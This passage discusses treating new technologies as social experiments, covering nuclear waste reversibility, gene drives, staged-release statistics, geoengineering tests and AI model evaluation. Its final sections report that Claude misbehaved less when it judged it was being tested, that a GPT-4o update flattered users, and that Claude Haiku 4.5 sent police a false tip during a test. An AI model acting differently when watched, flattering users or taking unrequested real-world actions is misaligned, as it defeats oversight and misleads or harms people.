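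Many technological risks are also collective. Someone can refuse a sunscreen that contains nanoparticles, but a chemical plant that might explode endangers all the residents nearby, including those who don't accept the risk. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Because a majority could sacrifice a few people for the common good, he adds safeguards: information, influence over the experiment, a right to withdraw, protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of risks. These safeguards are weaker than a veto, since residents who lose the vote on a chemical plant may be able to withdraw only by moving house.

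Van de Poel treats each of the sixteen conditions as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise the list as they gain experience with it. A checklist that claimed to settle every case would, he thinks, repeat the overconfidence of what Sheila Jasanoff calls "technologies of hubris", predictive methods that hide how uncertain their results are. This is sensible, but in practice, without a pass mark, a developer can easily persuade itself that it has done enough. Van de Poel also leaves open how to organise the public debate that is supposed to judge whether it has.

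### Who controls the experiment?

In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system she studies. She chooses it, sets the conditions, and decides when to begin and end. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argues that nobody is in this position when a technology enters society. An electricity supply includes operators, billing systems and laws as well as power stations and cables. People disagree about what the system is for, and so about what belongs to it. Operators may go on strike, or depart from a protocol they think is wrong. Everyone who tries to change the system does so from within it. Some of its behaviour, perhaps including large blackouts, may also emerge from interactions between the parts, in which case controlling each part does not control the whole.

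Kroes also has doubts about stopping an experiment. An engineer who loads a beam until it buckles can take the load off, but the beam stays bent. An experiment can also get out of control by disrupting the means of controlling it, as happened in the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster.

Van de Poel can answer much of this criticism, because he assumes that several parties run the experiment and asks them to divide the responsibilities. A regulator can order a recall without standing outside society. Kroes suggests that a "design experiment", in which practitioners repeatedly try something in its real setting and redesign it, may be a better model. But his more damaging criticism is that if developers redesign a technology during the trial, it becomes unclear what anyone has learned about which technology. Being able to change a technology makes problems easier to correct but monitoring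 results harder to interpret. If a company changes its product every month and a harm takes two years to appear, any of two dozen versions may have contributed.

Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, proposes a looser idea of control. Her main example is a robot that searches for victims after a disaster. The robot might meet round obstacles when its designers programmed it to avoid ones with straight edges, or its wheels might slip on an unfamiliar surface. Because the designers cannot anticipate every such problem, they exercise some of their control after they have put the robot into its environment, by measuring what it does, explaining its failures and improving it. Schiaffonati calls this "a posteriori" control and suggests that it could also apply to social experiments.

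The notion is a good description of how engineers learn, but it is an incomplete answer to the dilemma of control. Human operators supervise the rescue robot and can intervene when something goes wrong, whereas a society may measure and explain the effects of an entrenched technology for years without being able to change it. Schiaffonati calls the notion very preliminary.

### Does the word "experiment" matter?

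Some critics object to describing a new technology as a social experiment. Mollen (2025) reports in *LLMs beyond the lab* that the philosopher Martin Peterson considers the label essentially irrelevant, and lists Hansson among those who think it stretches the word "experiment" until the word loses its analytical value.

In 2013, Peterson and van de Poel argued over whether to treat new technologies as social experiments. Van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), describes the objection as being about a change of question, from whether a technology is ethically acceptable to whether it is an acceptable social experiment. Peterson's *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) criticises three possible reasons for adopting the idea. One possible advantage, raised in *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*,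 Oxford University Press's summary of a chapter in Peterson's textbook, is that the new question might be easier to answer. The summary also notes that no institution has formally tested the approach.

Peterson is right that calling a technology an experiment settles nothing. A government could require monitoring and a means of stopping without mentioning experiments, and the Israeli road officials used the word but provided no rule for stopping. But the difference between the two questions is useful, because "acceptable" sounds like a final verdict, whereas approval of an experiment should last only as long as the results support it.

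Hansson's objection is about science. He defines an experiment as a procedure in which somebody intervenes in something to obtain an outcome that is at least partly predictable, so that others can repeat it. Such experiments don't need a laboratory. Mende farmers in Sierra Leone, for example, have a word, *hungoo*, for trials such as planting two kinds of seed in adjacent rows and comparing the harvests. Van de Poel's broader definition, as Schiaffonati reports it, requires an intervention and an aim of learning from it, but does not require the experimenter to control the conditions.

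Krohn and Weyer fall somewhere in between. They agree that calling every social change an experiment would be too broad, and they look for hypotheses, arrangements for observing effects and an organised research process. However the word is used, Hansson's farmers can compare rows planted with different seed, while many product launches allow no such comparison. If a company releases a product everywhere at once and anxiety or car accidents then increase, it has no group without the product to compare against.

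### Language models outside the laboratory

Mollen sets aside the debate about the label and studies the narrower topic of research that tests large language models in schools, offices and other places where people might use them. These models are the AI systems behind chatbots and are trained on huge amounts of text. Mollen thinks such research is necessary because the alternatives are limited. Benchmarks, which are standardised tests, may cover only known abilities, and it is unclear how well their results carry over to ordinary use. They cannot measure social effects such as job losses. The models' internal workings are also hard to understand. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had about 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Researchers disagree about whether larger models acquire new abilities suddenly, but either way it is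 difficult to know everything a model can do.

Trials in real settings can fill some of the gaps in what is known about a new technology. New York City's public schools tested whether language models could help plan lessons, and the US Department of Defense tested five models, partly to see whether they gave staff quicker access to internal information. Such trials let an organisation learn whether a model suits its work and what rules its staff would need.

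Mollen is less confident that the discovery of a harm will lead to its correction. A carmaker can redesign a faulty part, but a language model is harder to change in response to a single bad outcome. At best, he writes, monitoring might prompt a recall. This understates what a developer can do with a model on its own computers. It can train the model further, filter its answers or change its standing instructions, although a change meant to fix one behaviour may affect others. Mollen's point applies better to the schools and offices that pay for access to somebody else's model. They can decide only whether and how to use it, so the teachers who first notice a problem may have no power to correct it.

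Private companies also run much of the research, choose its questions and may keep the results from the public, which shares the risk. Consent is no easier to obtain than in Martin and Schinzinger's account. An employee can hardly opt out of a system that her employer is testing throughout the office. Mollen (2025) concludes in his doctoral dissertation, *Prototype Ethics*, that research of this kind needs ethical governance but often cannot respect informed consent or the right to withdraw without drastic changes. This supports van de Poel's decision to give up individual consent, but it also casts doubt on his condition that subjects can withdraw, which was meant to compensate for the lack of consent.

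### ChatGPT and the eight control conditions

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is a useful test of the framework because it is widely used and OpenAI controls the computers on which it runs. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that generative AI, which produces text and images, is an extreme case of unregulated experimentation on the public. The judgements below about how ChatGPT works and how it reached the public are not van de Poel's.

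| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Partly met | OpenAI can study how people use the service. Many effects appear elsewhere, as when students cheat in exams or lawyers submit invented cases to courts. |
| Ability and willingness to stop | Partly met | OpenAI can change or switch off the service centrally. Its willingness is less certain where a harm is slow or disputed and stopping would cost it customers. |
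| Containment | Partly met | OpenAI can refuse requests and close accounts. It cannot follow an answer that somebody has copied, and Taylor finds no clear boundary between a test area and the rest of the world. |
| Conscious scaling up | Unmet | OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the general public in November 2022. Use then grew with demand, without a series of steps that each waited for evidence about social effects. |
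| Flexibility and avoidance of lock-in | Partly met | OpenAI can update the model without recalling anything, and rival chatbots exist. Mollen warns that institutions may become locked in as they build such models into their work. |
| Resilience | Partly met | Teachers and judges can still check work by other means. Taylor argues that generative AI weakens the shared sources that people rely on for such checks. |
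| Clear responsibilities | Partly met | OpenAI is plainly responsible for running the model. Responsibility for evaluating its effects on schools, courts and workplaces is scattered, and Taylor objects that much regulation leaves safety to individual users. |
| Reversibility or compensation | Unmet | Switching off the service would not undo decisions based on its answers. Many people harmed at second hand would be hard to identify, and so hard to compensate. |

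Another assessor might reach different verdicts on some of these conditions. Someone who looked only at the technical ability to stop would mark that condition as met, and the verdict on resilience rests more on Taylor's argument than on measurements. The difference between early control and later correction is clearer. OpenAI gave up much of its early control when it opened the service to the public, but it kept considerable power to correct the model afterwards because the model stays on its own computers. That power does not extend to what people have already done with the answers, so switching ChatGPT off would not remove the lawyers' briefs with invented cases from the courts' files.

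## When can such an experiment be stopped and its effects undone?

Stopping a technology and undoing its effects require different abilities. In *Reversible Experiments* (2016), Jan Peter Bergen considers a technology reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its undesirable consequences.

A ban on asbestos insulation stops new installation but does not undo the effects of past use. The asbestos already in schools stays in the walls, and people who breathed the fibres decades ago still fall ill. A shipping company that cleans a beach after an oil spill but keeps running tankers has repaired a harm without stopping the activity that caused it.

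Bergen applied his conditions to the deep geological disposal of nuclear waste. Operators seal spent reactor fuel, or the waste left after reprocessing it, in canisters and place them in tunnels hundreds of metres down. They eventually fill the tunnels and close the site, after which clay and rock are supposed to keep people safe without further human action. Finland granted the first operating licence for a used-fuel repository in October 2026, as World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports. The operator, Posiva, still has to finish tests before it buries any fuel. It expects to bury about 3,300 canisters and continue until the 2120s.

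### Could a country switch to another method?

The waste would remain even if disposal were abandoned, so Bergen asks whether an authorised body could reasonably switch to another method if problems arose. He bases his answer on American history from 1944 to 1987.

In 1957 a committee of the National Research Council reported that burying nuclear waste could be safe and feasible, and that the waste could go underground "without concern for its recovery". This suited the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power and wanted reactors built. Because burial seemed to solve the problem, the commission paid little attention to alternatives until the mid-1970s. In 1970 it proposed a first site at Lyons, Kansas, but gave it up two years later, partly because of old oil and gas boreholes in the area. A plan to store waste at the surface, where people could retrieve it, failed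 in 1975. Opponents feared that the stores would become cheap permanent dumps.

In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel, which separates plutonium that could be used in weapons. Unreprocessed fuel stays dangerous for longer, so permanent burial looked more necessary. A 1982 act called for working repositories by 1998, and in 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration abandoned Yucca Mountain in 2011, but geological disposal remained the preferred method.

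Bergen concludes that the United States had become locked in to waste burial without operating a single civil repository. Laws, research programmes, regulations and a habit of equating safety with containment tied it to burial, and each commitment made the next one more likely.

One objection is that governments keep choosing burial because nothing better exists. Bergen concedes that nobody can prove what governments would do if they had a better option. His best reply is that the alternatives are poor partly because so little work has gone into them.

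France's experience gives some reason to doubt this. A 1991 law ordered research into burial, long-term storage, and transmutation, which would turn long-lived atoms into shorter-lived ones. Amblard and Salmon (2026), in *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, a French parliamentary report, describe how storage and transmutation were set aside. Storage depends on maintenance, and nobody can guarantee that society will keep it up. Transmutation needs a new generation of reactors and would treat only some of the radioactive elements. In March 2026 an expert committee again found no realistic alternative to burial.

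France considered alternatives and still chose burial, though it broke a promise to test granite as well as clay. This weakens Bergen's explanation more than his conclusion, because a country can choose a technology for good reasons and still be unable to abandon it. In *Experimenting with Nuclear Waste*, Taebi, van de Poel and Bergen (2016) accept that stopping completely may be impossible, and advise keeping other options open even if burial now seems the safest.

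### How far can operators retrieve the waste?

Planners of nuclear waste repositories already provide for retrievability, the ability to take waste packages back out. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency gives four reasons for wanting it: later generations might use the spent fuel as a resource, they might find a way to make it less harmful, the repository might perform worse than expected, or public attitudes might change.

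Drawing on the sociologist Yannick Barthe, Bergen objects that retrieving the waste becomes harder as the reasons for doing so become stronger. New treatments will take a long time to develop, and predictions about the repository become less reliable the further ahead they reach. Meanwhile, workers seal in the packages and fill the tunnels. They finally close the site perhaps a century after the first canister goes down, and retrieval is then no longer realistic.

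France can license Cigéo, its proposed repository for radioactive waste, only if disposal stays reversible for at least 100 years. ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, takes this to mean that later generations can continue the project or reconsider earlier choices, including by retrieving waste packages. The operator expects to bury the first waste around 2050, and Parliament would have to pass a law before the final closure around 2150. Until then, the packages must stay strong enough to move, and the cells that hold them must withstand the pressure of the surrounding clay.

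Keeping retrieval possible also creates safety risks. As Amblard and Salmon explain, a repository reaches its best passive safety only after closure. Until then, people have to ventilate it, monitor it and prevent fires. Taking packages out would expose workers to radiation, and somebody might drop one. A government that delayed closure so that it could still correct a mistake could therefore cause an accident that earlier closure would have prevented.

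There is little experience to show how well retrieval would work. Posiva's rehearsal includes bringing a damaged canister back to the surface, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Finland begins trial run of Onkalo repository*. This is a useful test of the equipment, but it is much easier than reopening a whole repository after a century.

Germany is trying to retrieve some 126,000 barrels of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste from Asse II, an unstable salt mine that took in waste in the 1960s and 1970s. Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany probes Asse II waste* reports that the operator looked into one chamber for the first time in decades, through a hole the size of a tennis ball. The operator now says it must build a new shaft before it can start the underground work for retrieval (BGE, *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval*, 2026). It has given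 no new date for removing the first barrel (Azernews, *Start of radioactive waste removal from Germany's Asse mine postponed indefinitely*, 2026).

The French state promised in 1997 that the storage of toxic (but not radioactive) waste at StocaMine, an old potash mine, would be reversible, as the deputy Mathilde Panot recalls in her parliamentary question *StocaMine, principe de précaution et réversibilité de l'enfouissement*. A fire ended deliveries in 2002. By then the site had taken in forbidden waste and lacked reliable records, and Amblard and Salmon add that the containers decayed and the galleries gradually closed in. Opponents of permanent burial argued before the Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg (2025) that the official assessment had left out the alternatives, but the court allowed permanent confinement. According to a summary in Ground News' *StocaMine*, the court found that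 removing 42,000 tonnes was no longer safe, partly because the mine had deteriorated. The Alsace authority said it would appeal.

Amblard and Salmon think Cigéo avoids StocaMine's mistakes, especially the choice of an old, weakened mine. They may be right, but StocaMine's promise failed in under thirty years, and Cigéo's has to last at least a hundred.

### Four ways of undoing consequences

Nobody can return the world exactly to its earlier state. Bergen describes four ways to approximate this, starting with the closest, and recommends exhausting each before relying on the next.

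Remediation means removing the source of the problem and letting natural processes repair the damage. The CFC phase-out worked roughly this way. Governments ended production, and the atmosphere is slowly clearing itself. Remediation works only if the system can recover, and it does not help people harmed in the meantime. Radioactive waste also eventually becomes harmless by itself, but Bergen does not count this as remediation because nobody is actively removing the source and the decay takes far longer than any institution has lasted.

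In reconstruction, people remove the source and then rebuild what it damaged. A town might dig out contaminated soil, bring in clean soil and replant. This takes money and technical skill, and the cleanup can create new hazards. Retrieving nuclear waste would be only a first step, because it moves the source without eliminating it. Bergen suggests transmutation combined with chemical separation as a possible next step, which in theory could reduce how long the waste stays dangerous to 500 to 1,000 years.

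Containment leaves the source of danger in place and puts a barrier between it and possible victims. The barrier has to last as long as the danger does. Van de Poel's conditions include containment of risks, but Bergen considers this too narrow because containment is only one way of undoing harm. A good barrier can also obstruct better remedies. For example, setting waste in glass to stop it from leaking makes it harder to treat later.

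Compensation is the last resort, since it leaves both the source of the harm and the damage in place. Someone must be able to identify the victims and still have money to pay them, which is difficult if the victims will be born in a thousand years. Taebi and his co-authors therefore advise planning for compensation early.

Geological disposal relies mainly on containment. Bergen concludes that it fails the second condition as well as the first, because it does not use every possible way of undoing harm and makes better ways difficult to adopt later. This standard is demanding, since burial fails it by comparison with transmutation, a treatment that does not yet exist on a useful scale. The French evidence makes transmutation look less promising than Bergen hoped. Amblard and Salmon report that it cannot be used on waste already set in glass, and that the elements it could treat take up a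 fifteenth to a twentieth of the volume of the other radioactive products in a high-level package. But the problem with glass supports Bergen's other point, that a decision about containment can rule out a remedy before anyone has developed it.

Being able to undo a technology's effects can conflict with being able to stop using it. Transmutation might make nuclear waste easier to deal with, but it would need expensive plants that a country could find hard to abandon. In his thesis, *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (2017), Bergen calls this the reversibility paradox. He concludes that full reversibility is neither feasible nor desirable, and asks that technologies be "as reversible as reasonably achievable". He leaves open how to decide what is reasonable before people understand the benefits and hazards.

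### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a population by itself, whereas nuclear waste stays in place unless something moves it. A parent with an ordinary gene on only one of a pair of chromosomes passes it to about half its offspring. A typical engineered drive includes CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. CRISPR cuts the other chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive, even if it doesn't benefit them. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria mosquitoes and invasive rodents.

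Suppose a gene drive starts with 1 per cent of the gene copies in a freely mixing population, always copies itself successfully and does its carriers no harm. The ordinary version survives only in offspring that inherit it from both parents, so its share is squared each generation. It falls from 99 per cent to 98, then 96, then 92. By the sixth generation the drive has 47 per cent of the copies, and by the ninth more than 99 per cent. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 1 per cent.

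Real gene drives work less well than ideal ones because some cuts heal in ways that make the gene resistant. Even so, Noble, Adlam, Church and colleagues (2018) found in their models that a few released animals could often spread a drive widely, including into neighbouring populations (*Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*). Nobody could recall the offspring, just as a developer cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weights AI model.

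In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies recommended testing in phases, from the laboratory to field trials and then to staged releases, with monitoring afterwards. Cage experiments can reveal a great deal about the drive itself. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within eleven generations. But a cage has no predators that depend on the mosquitoes, and no neighbouring populations. An isolated island would be a better test, provided that no mosquito carrying the drive left by boat. A self-sustaining drive could spread beyond its first open trial and become a full release.

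Another proposal is to design drives that die out. In a "daisy chain", the drive has several parts, and each helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it becomes rarer as carriers mate with wild animals. Once it has gone, the second part loses its advantage too, and so on down the chain. This should limit how far the change spreads, but the altered genes may linger for generations. The parts could also, in principle, rearrange into a drive that sustains itself. The design cannot restore an animal population that the drive has already reduced.

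A reversal drive is a second gene drive meant to spread through the population and overwrite the first. Esvelt, Smidler, Catteruccia and colleagues proposed the idea in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (2014), but acknowledged that a reversal drive would leave its own cutting machinery in the animals and would not necessarily reverse ecological changes. It may also fail to remove the first drive. In some of the models in *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives* (Vella and colleagues, 2017), the original drive persisted alongside the reversal drive, or the two rose and fell in cycles. A reversal drive also could not work if the first drive had already wiped out the species.

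For a self-sustaining drive, then, almost all the dependable control comes before the first open release.

### Stopping and undoing compared

Whether people can stop a technology depends on where it is used as well as what it is. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of nuclear power, which the industry had promised would be cheap, and new environmental laws helped opponents challenge projects in court. Private investors lost interest, and expansion had halted by the end of the 1970s.

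The French state kept building reactors, but the electricity company EDF took control of power stations from the atomic energy agency, whose reactors also produced plutonium, and switched to a design better suited to generating electricity. Bergen calls this a partial reversal. It is the weakest entry in the table below because France undid an earlier choice of reactor, not an injury to health or the environment. France did not stop its programme, but this does not prove that it could not have done so.

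| | Consequences largely undoable | Consequences not undoable at present |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppable | CFCs: governments ended nearly all production, and the ozone layer is recovering over decades. | American reactor expansion: construction stalled, but the spent fuel remains. |
| Hard to stop | French nuclear power: the programme continued, but EDF replaced the earlier reactor type. | Geological disposal in the United States: policy is locked in, and closing a repository would put the waste out of practical reach. |

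## Can a small release reveal the effects of a large one?

When nobody can undo a harm, it matters how many people the technology has reached before anyone notices. Staged release can keep that number small, but only if the experience of the first ten thousand users says something about the experience of the next ten million. Whether it does depends on the kind of effect:

- Rare individual harms strike a few users out of many.
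- Slow harms take months or years to appear in anyone.
- Some harms depend on who the users are, and early users are seldom typical.
- Others exist only at scale, because they come from many people using the technology at once. Changes in labour markets and public debate are of this kind, and so is the danger of everyone depending on the same system.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

If a harm strikes a fraction *p* of users, each user escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* unconnected users all escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case needs the chance of seeing none to be 5 per cent:

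(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The top is almost exactly −3, and the bottom is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 users. With only 10,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that the trial would include no cases of the harm.

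By the same rule, if none of *n* users has been harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/*n*. A trial that finds no harm among 10,000 people could therefore miss a harm that affects 3 in every 10,000, which would be 240,000 people in a service with 800 million users.

All this assumes that somebody recognises every case. If only one case in ten comes to the developer's attention, the 30,000 users become 300,000.

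Seeing a case does not show what caused it, because people also have accidents, fall ill and lose their jobs without using a new product. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 people have a mental-health crisis in a given month, and a product adds one more. Thirty thousand users would then have about 33 crises instead of 30, but chance alone often moves such a count by five or six. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer would need to compare about 1.6 million users with as many similar non-users. That is more than fifty times as many users as it takes to see a single case.

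Staged release can supply a comparison group, because at every stage but the last some people are still waiting for access. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run controlled trials of AI models. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, lists phased rollouts among the ways to get better evidence. But the developer has to choose at random who gets access first. If it serves whoever signs up earliest, the people with access will differ from the people without it in ways that have nothing to do with the product.

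### Mental distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of ChatGPT users, listed below, who show signs of serious mental distress. The numbers of people are those shares multiplied by the 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

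| Signs in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | Expected in a trial of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 7 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so they do not add up to a total.

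At these rates, by the rule of three, about 4,300 users would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one person with possible psychosis or mania, and 2,000 would be enough for either of the other two signs. A one-week trial of 10,000 people would almost certainly have turned up at least one case of each.

The trial would not have shown whether ChatGPT had anything to do with the seven cases. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any large group of users will include some people suffering from it. The company gives no figures for similar people who don't use the chatbot. Seven cases are also too few to estimate the rate reliably, since another trial with the same underlying rate could find anywhere from two to thirteen. If ChatGPT had doubled the rate of psychosis among its users, a trial of this size could well have missed the increase.

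The counts themselves are uncertain. OpenAI's detection system can't catch enough of the real cases without raising some false alarms, and when a condition is rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If one person in 10,000 is ill, a test that catches every ill person and wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000 will flag about ten healthy people for every ill one.

Someone also has to look for the effects during a small release. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it was adding emotional reliance, and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for future models. The announcement came almost three years after ChatGPT opened to the public, and six months after OpenAI rolled back an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. A small trial in 2022 might have included people who were becoming too attached to the chatbot, without anyone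 counting them. Reading a sample of messages would have been a poor substitute for following users, since only about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A reviewer would need to read about 30,000 random messages to be fairly sure of finding one.

### Slow harms and untypical users

Adding users cannot make up for lack of time. A developer that gives a chatbot to a million people for one month collects as much use as it would from 83,000 people over a year, but it learns nothing about what happens in the eighth month. If students who let a chatbot write their essays end up unable to write, this may take several school years to show. To catch such a harm before a wide release, a developer would have to hold its product back for years. It could instead widen access and keep following the first users, but many more people would be exposed by the time it found the harm.

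Early users can also differ from the public in ways that hide a harm. For example, a harm might strike 1 in 100 people with a particular vulnerability, and nobody else. If 1 per cent of the public have the vulnerability, the harm strikes 1 person in 10,000. By the rule of three, a release to a representative group would then need 30,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of at least one case. If the early users are mostly software developers, and only 0.1 per cent of early users are vulnerable, the release would need 300,000.

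The obvious remedy is to recruit more vulnerable people, but this conflicts with van de Poel's condition that such people should stay out of an experiment, receive extra protection or particularly benefit from it. Extra protection is probably the best compromise, though it also limits what the trial can reveal. If a counsellor watches over every vulnerable tester, the trial doesn't show how the product affects vulnerable people without one.

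Early users may also use a product differently from later ones. Paskov and colleagues warn that people's skill with AI changes along with the technology, so a finding about last year's users may not hold for this year's. A novice who couldn't get anything dangerous out of a model in its first month may be able to after a year of practice.

### Effects that exist only at scale

Results from a small trial may not hold for a large release, even when the trial's users are typical and it lasts for years. If 500 job applicants use a chatbot to write their cover letters, their letters may stand out and win them more interviews. But if every applicant uses it, no letter stands out, and employers may stop reading them. The trial would correctly measure the benefit to its 500 participants, but that benefit would disappear once everyone had the chatbot.

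Small releases can also miss the risks of shared dependence. When one hospital's scheduling system fails, neighbouring hospitals can take its patients. If they all use the same system, it may fail at all of them at once. Single-hospital trials would not reveal this, however many were run, because the neighbouring hospitals' systems would still be working during each trial.

A developer can learn more about effects that depend on widespread use by releasing its product to everyone in one town instead of to the same number of people scattered across a country. Employers in the town would then receive many polished cover letters, and its hospitals would all use the same system. But the trial would show only part of what a national release would do, because the employers could still hire from elsewhere and the hospitals could still send patients to the next town.

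Researchers have to forecast the effects that trials cannot reveal. One way is the Delphi method, in which they question a panel of experts until the panel nearly agrees. Mollen mentions a study that used this method to ask how language models might affect scientific work, but he doubts that anyone can predict with much confidence what such models will do in complicated social settings. The same problem led Collingridge to give up on prediction.

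### Testing solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, for example with a layer of fine droplets in the stratosphere. Some scientists think nobody can fully test it without deploying it.

One of their reasons is that a small release would not show how large the droplets in a lasting layer would grow. Aircraft could spray a little sulphur into clean air, and researchers could watch the first droplets form. But a lasting layer would need repeated spraying into air that already contains droplets. According to current theory, the existing droplets would then grow, and larger droplets are less effective at cooling the Earth. Researchers would need a full-scale layer to measure how much less effective they are.

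Ordinary variation in the weather hides the effects of a small release. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo put 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C, and the Asian monsoon weakened the following summer. Two eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released an estimated 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, and scientists could not measure any effect on the climate. A trial release big enough to have a measurable effect might therefore be big enough to disrupt the rains that billions of people rely on. It would also be hard to end, because the climate would warm much faster after a sudden stop than if the trial had never begun.

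MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, set out to check the claim that "geoengineering cannot be tested without full-scale implementation". There is no second Earth to serve as a comparison group, so they proposed switching the cooling on and off and looking for changes in the climate that follow the same rhythm. They simulated this in a climate model by varying the strength of the sun. They then worked out how far off an estimate of the climate's response would typically be, as a fraction of the response itself:

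error = 1 ÷ (*s* × *u* × √*N*)

Here *u* is the strength of the test in watts per square metre, *N* is its length in years, and *s* measures how clearly the effect stands out from natural variation. *s* is 0.83 for global temperature but only 0.27 for rainfall over India. A test of 1 watt per square metre would have a little over a quarter of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. At that strength, it would take about 20 years to measure the effect on global temperature to within 25 per cent, and about 50 years to measure the effect on Indian rainfall to within 50 per cent. Halving the strength would quadruple the time needed.

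Scientists can still use a smaller test to answer a narrower question, such as whether the climate is much more sensitive than they think. A ten-year test at 0.4 watts per square metre would let them conclude, with 90 per cent confidence, that the temperature response to full deployment is no more than 1.5°C above the test's estimate.

The test would never reveal effects that take longer to appear than the test lasts, such as some changes in ocean circulation. A short test, taken at face value, would also greatly overstate the long-term harm to the monsoon, because land responds faster than sea and the contrast between them influences the monsoon. In the model, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times as much per degree of global temperature change when the cooling followed a two-year cycle as it did over the long term.

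This is a good reply to the objection about weather, at least for global temperature. It doesn't answer the objection about droplets, because the researchers dimmed the sun in their model and did not simulate droplets. They also accept that a test on this scale could accurately be described as a "sub-scale deployment". So the two sides agree that measuring the climate's response means deploying the technology to some extent, and disagree mainly about how much can be learned from a partial deployment.

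### How well do tests predict what happens in use?

AI developers try to learn about a release's effects beforehand by testing the model themselves. They usually use benchmarks, but Paskov and colleagues report that these alone "poorly predict downstream impacts", especially on economically or strategically important tasks. Their interviews were about human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Researchers can use such a study to test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, which they could not learn from the model's score on a biology quiz.

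Most of these studies are small. The 16 that the researchers discussed had a median of 110 participants, ranging from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. By the rule of three, a study of 110 people that found no case of some harm could not rule out a rate as high as 1 in 37. Developers should therefore not read these studies as evidence that rare harms are absent, though this is no criticism of studies designed to measure average performance. Most of the studies also used convenience samples, recruited through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

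Kroes's objection about technologies that change during a trial applies here too. Paskov and colleagues note that a developer may update its model partway through a study. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of the model, but then their results apply to a version the public may no longer be using.

OpenAI's work on mental distress allows a rough comparison between test results and ordinary use. The company scored an updated version of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and also estimated how the update had changed answers in ordinary use. The middle column below is calculated from the test scores. For conversations about psychosis and mania, the share of answers that fell short of the company's standard dropped from 73 to 8 per cent, a relative fall of 89 per cent.

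| Area | Fall in substandard answers, difficult tests | Fall in substandard answers, ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of change in all three areas and roughly the right size in one. In the other two, they overestimated the improvement users got. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its newer tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so exact agreement would have been surprising. Both columns also use OpenAI's own standard for a good answer, and clinicians who rated answers for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Neither column measures whether users fared any better.

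A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In one experiment, Anthropic had its Claude model judge whether its situation was a test or real before acting. According to the company's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a similar warning from Anthropic's safety documentation for a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In one set of extreme scenarios, the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would really behave. This is a reason to rely less on laboratory tests and more on a small release with close monitoring.

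### A false tip to the police

Monitoring can be slow even when the event is simple and leaves a written record. On 18 July 2026, in a test rather than a release to users, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site that asks the public for information.

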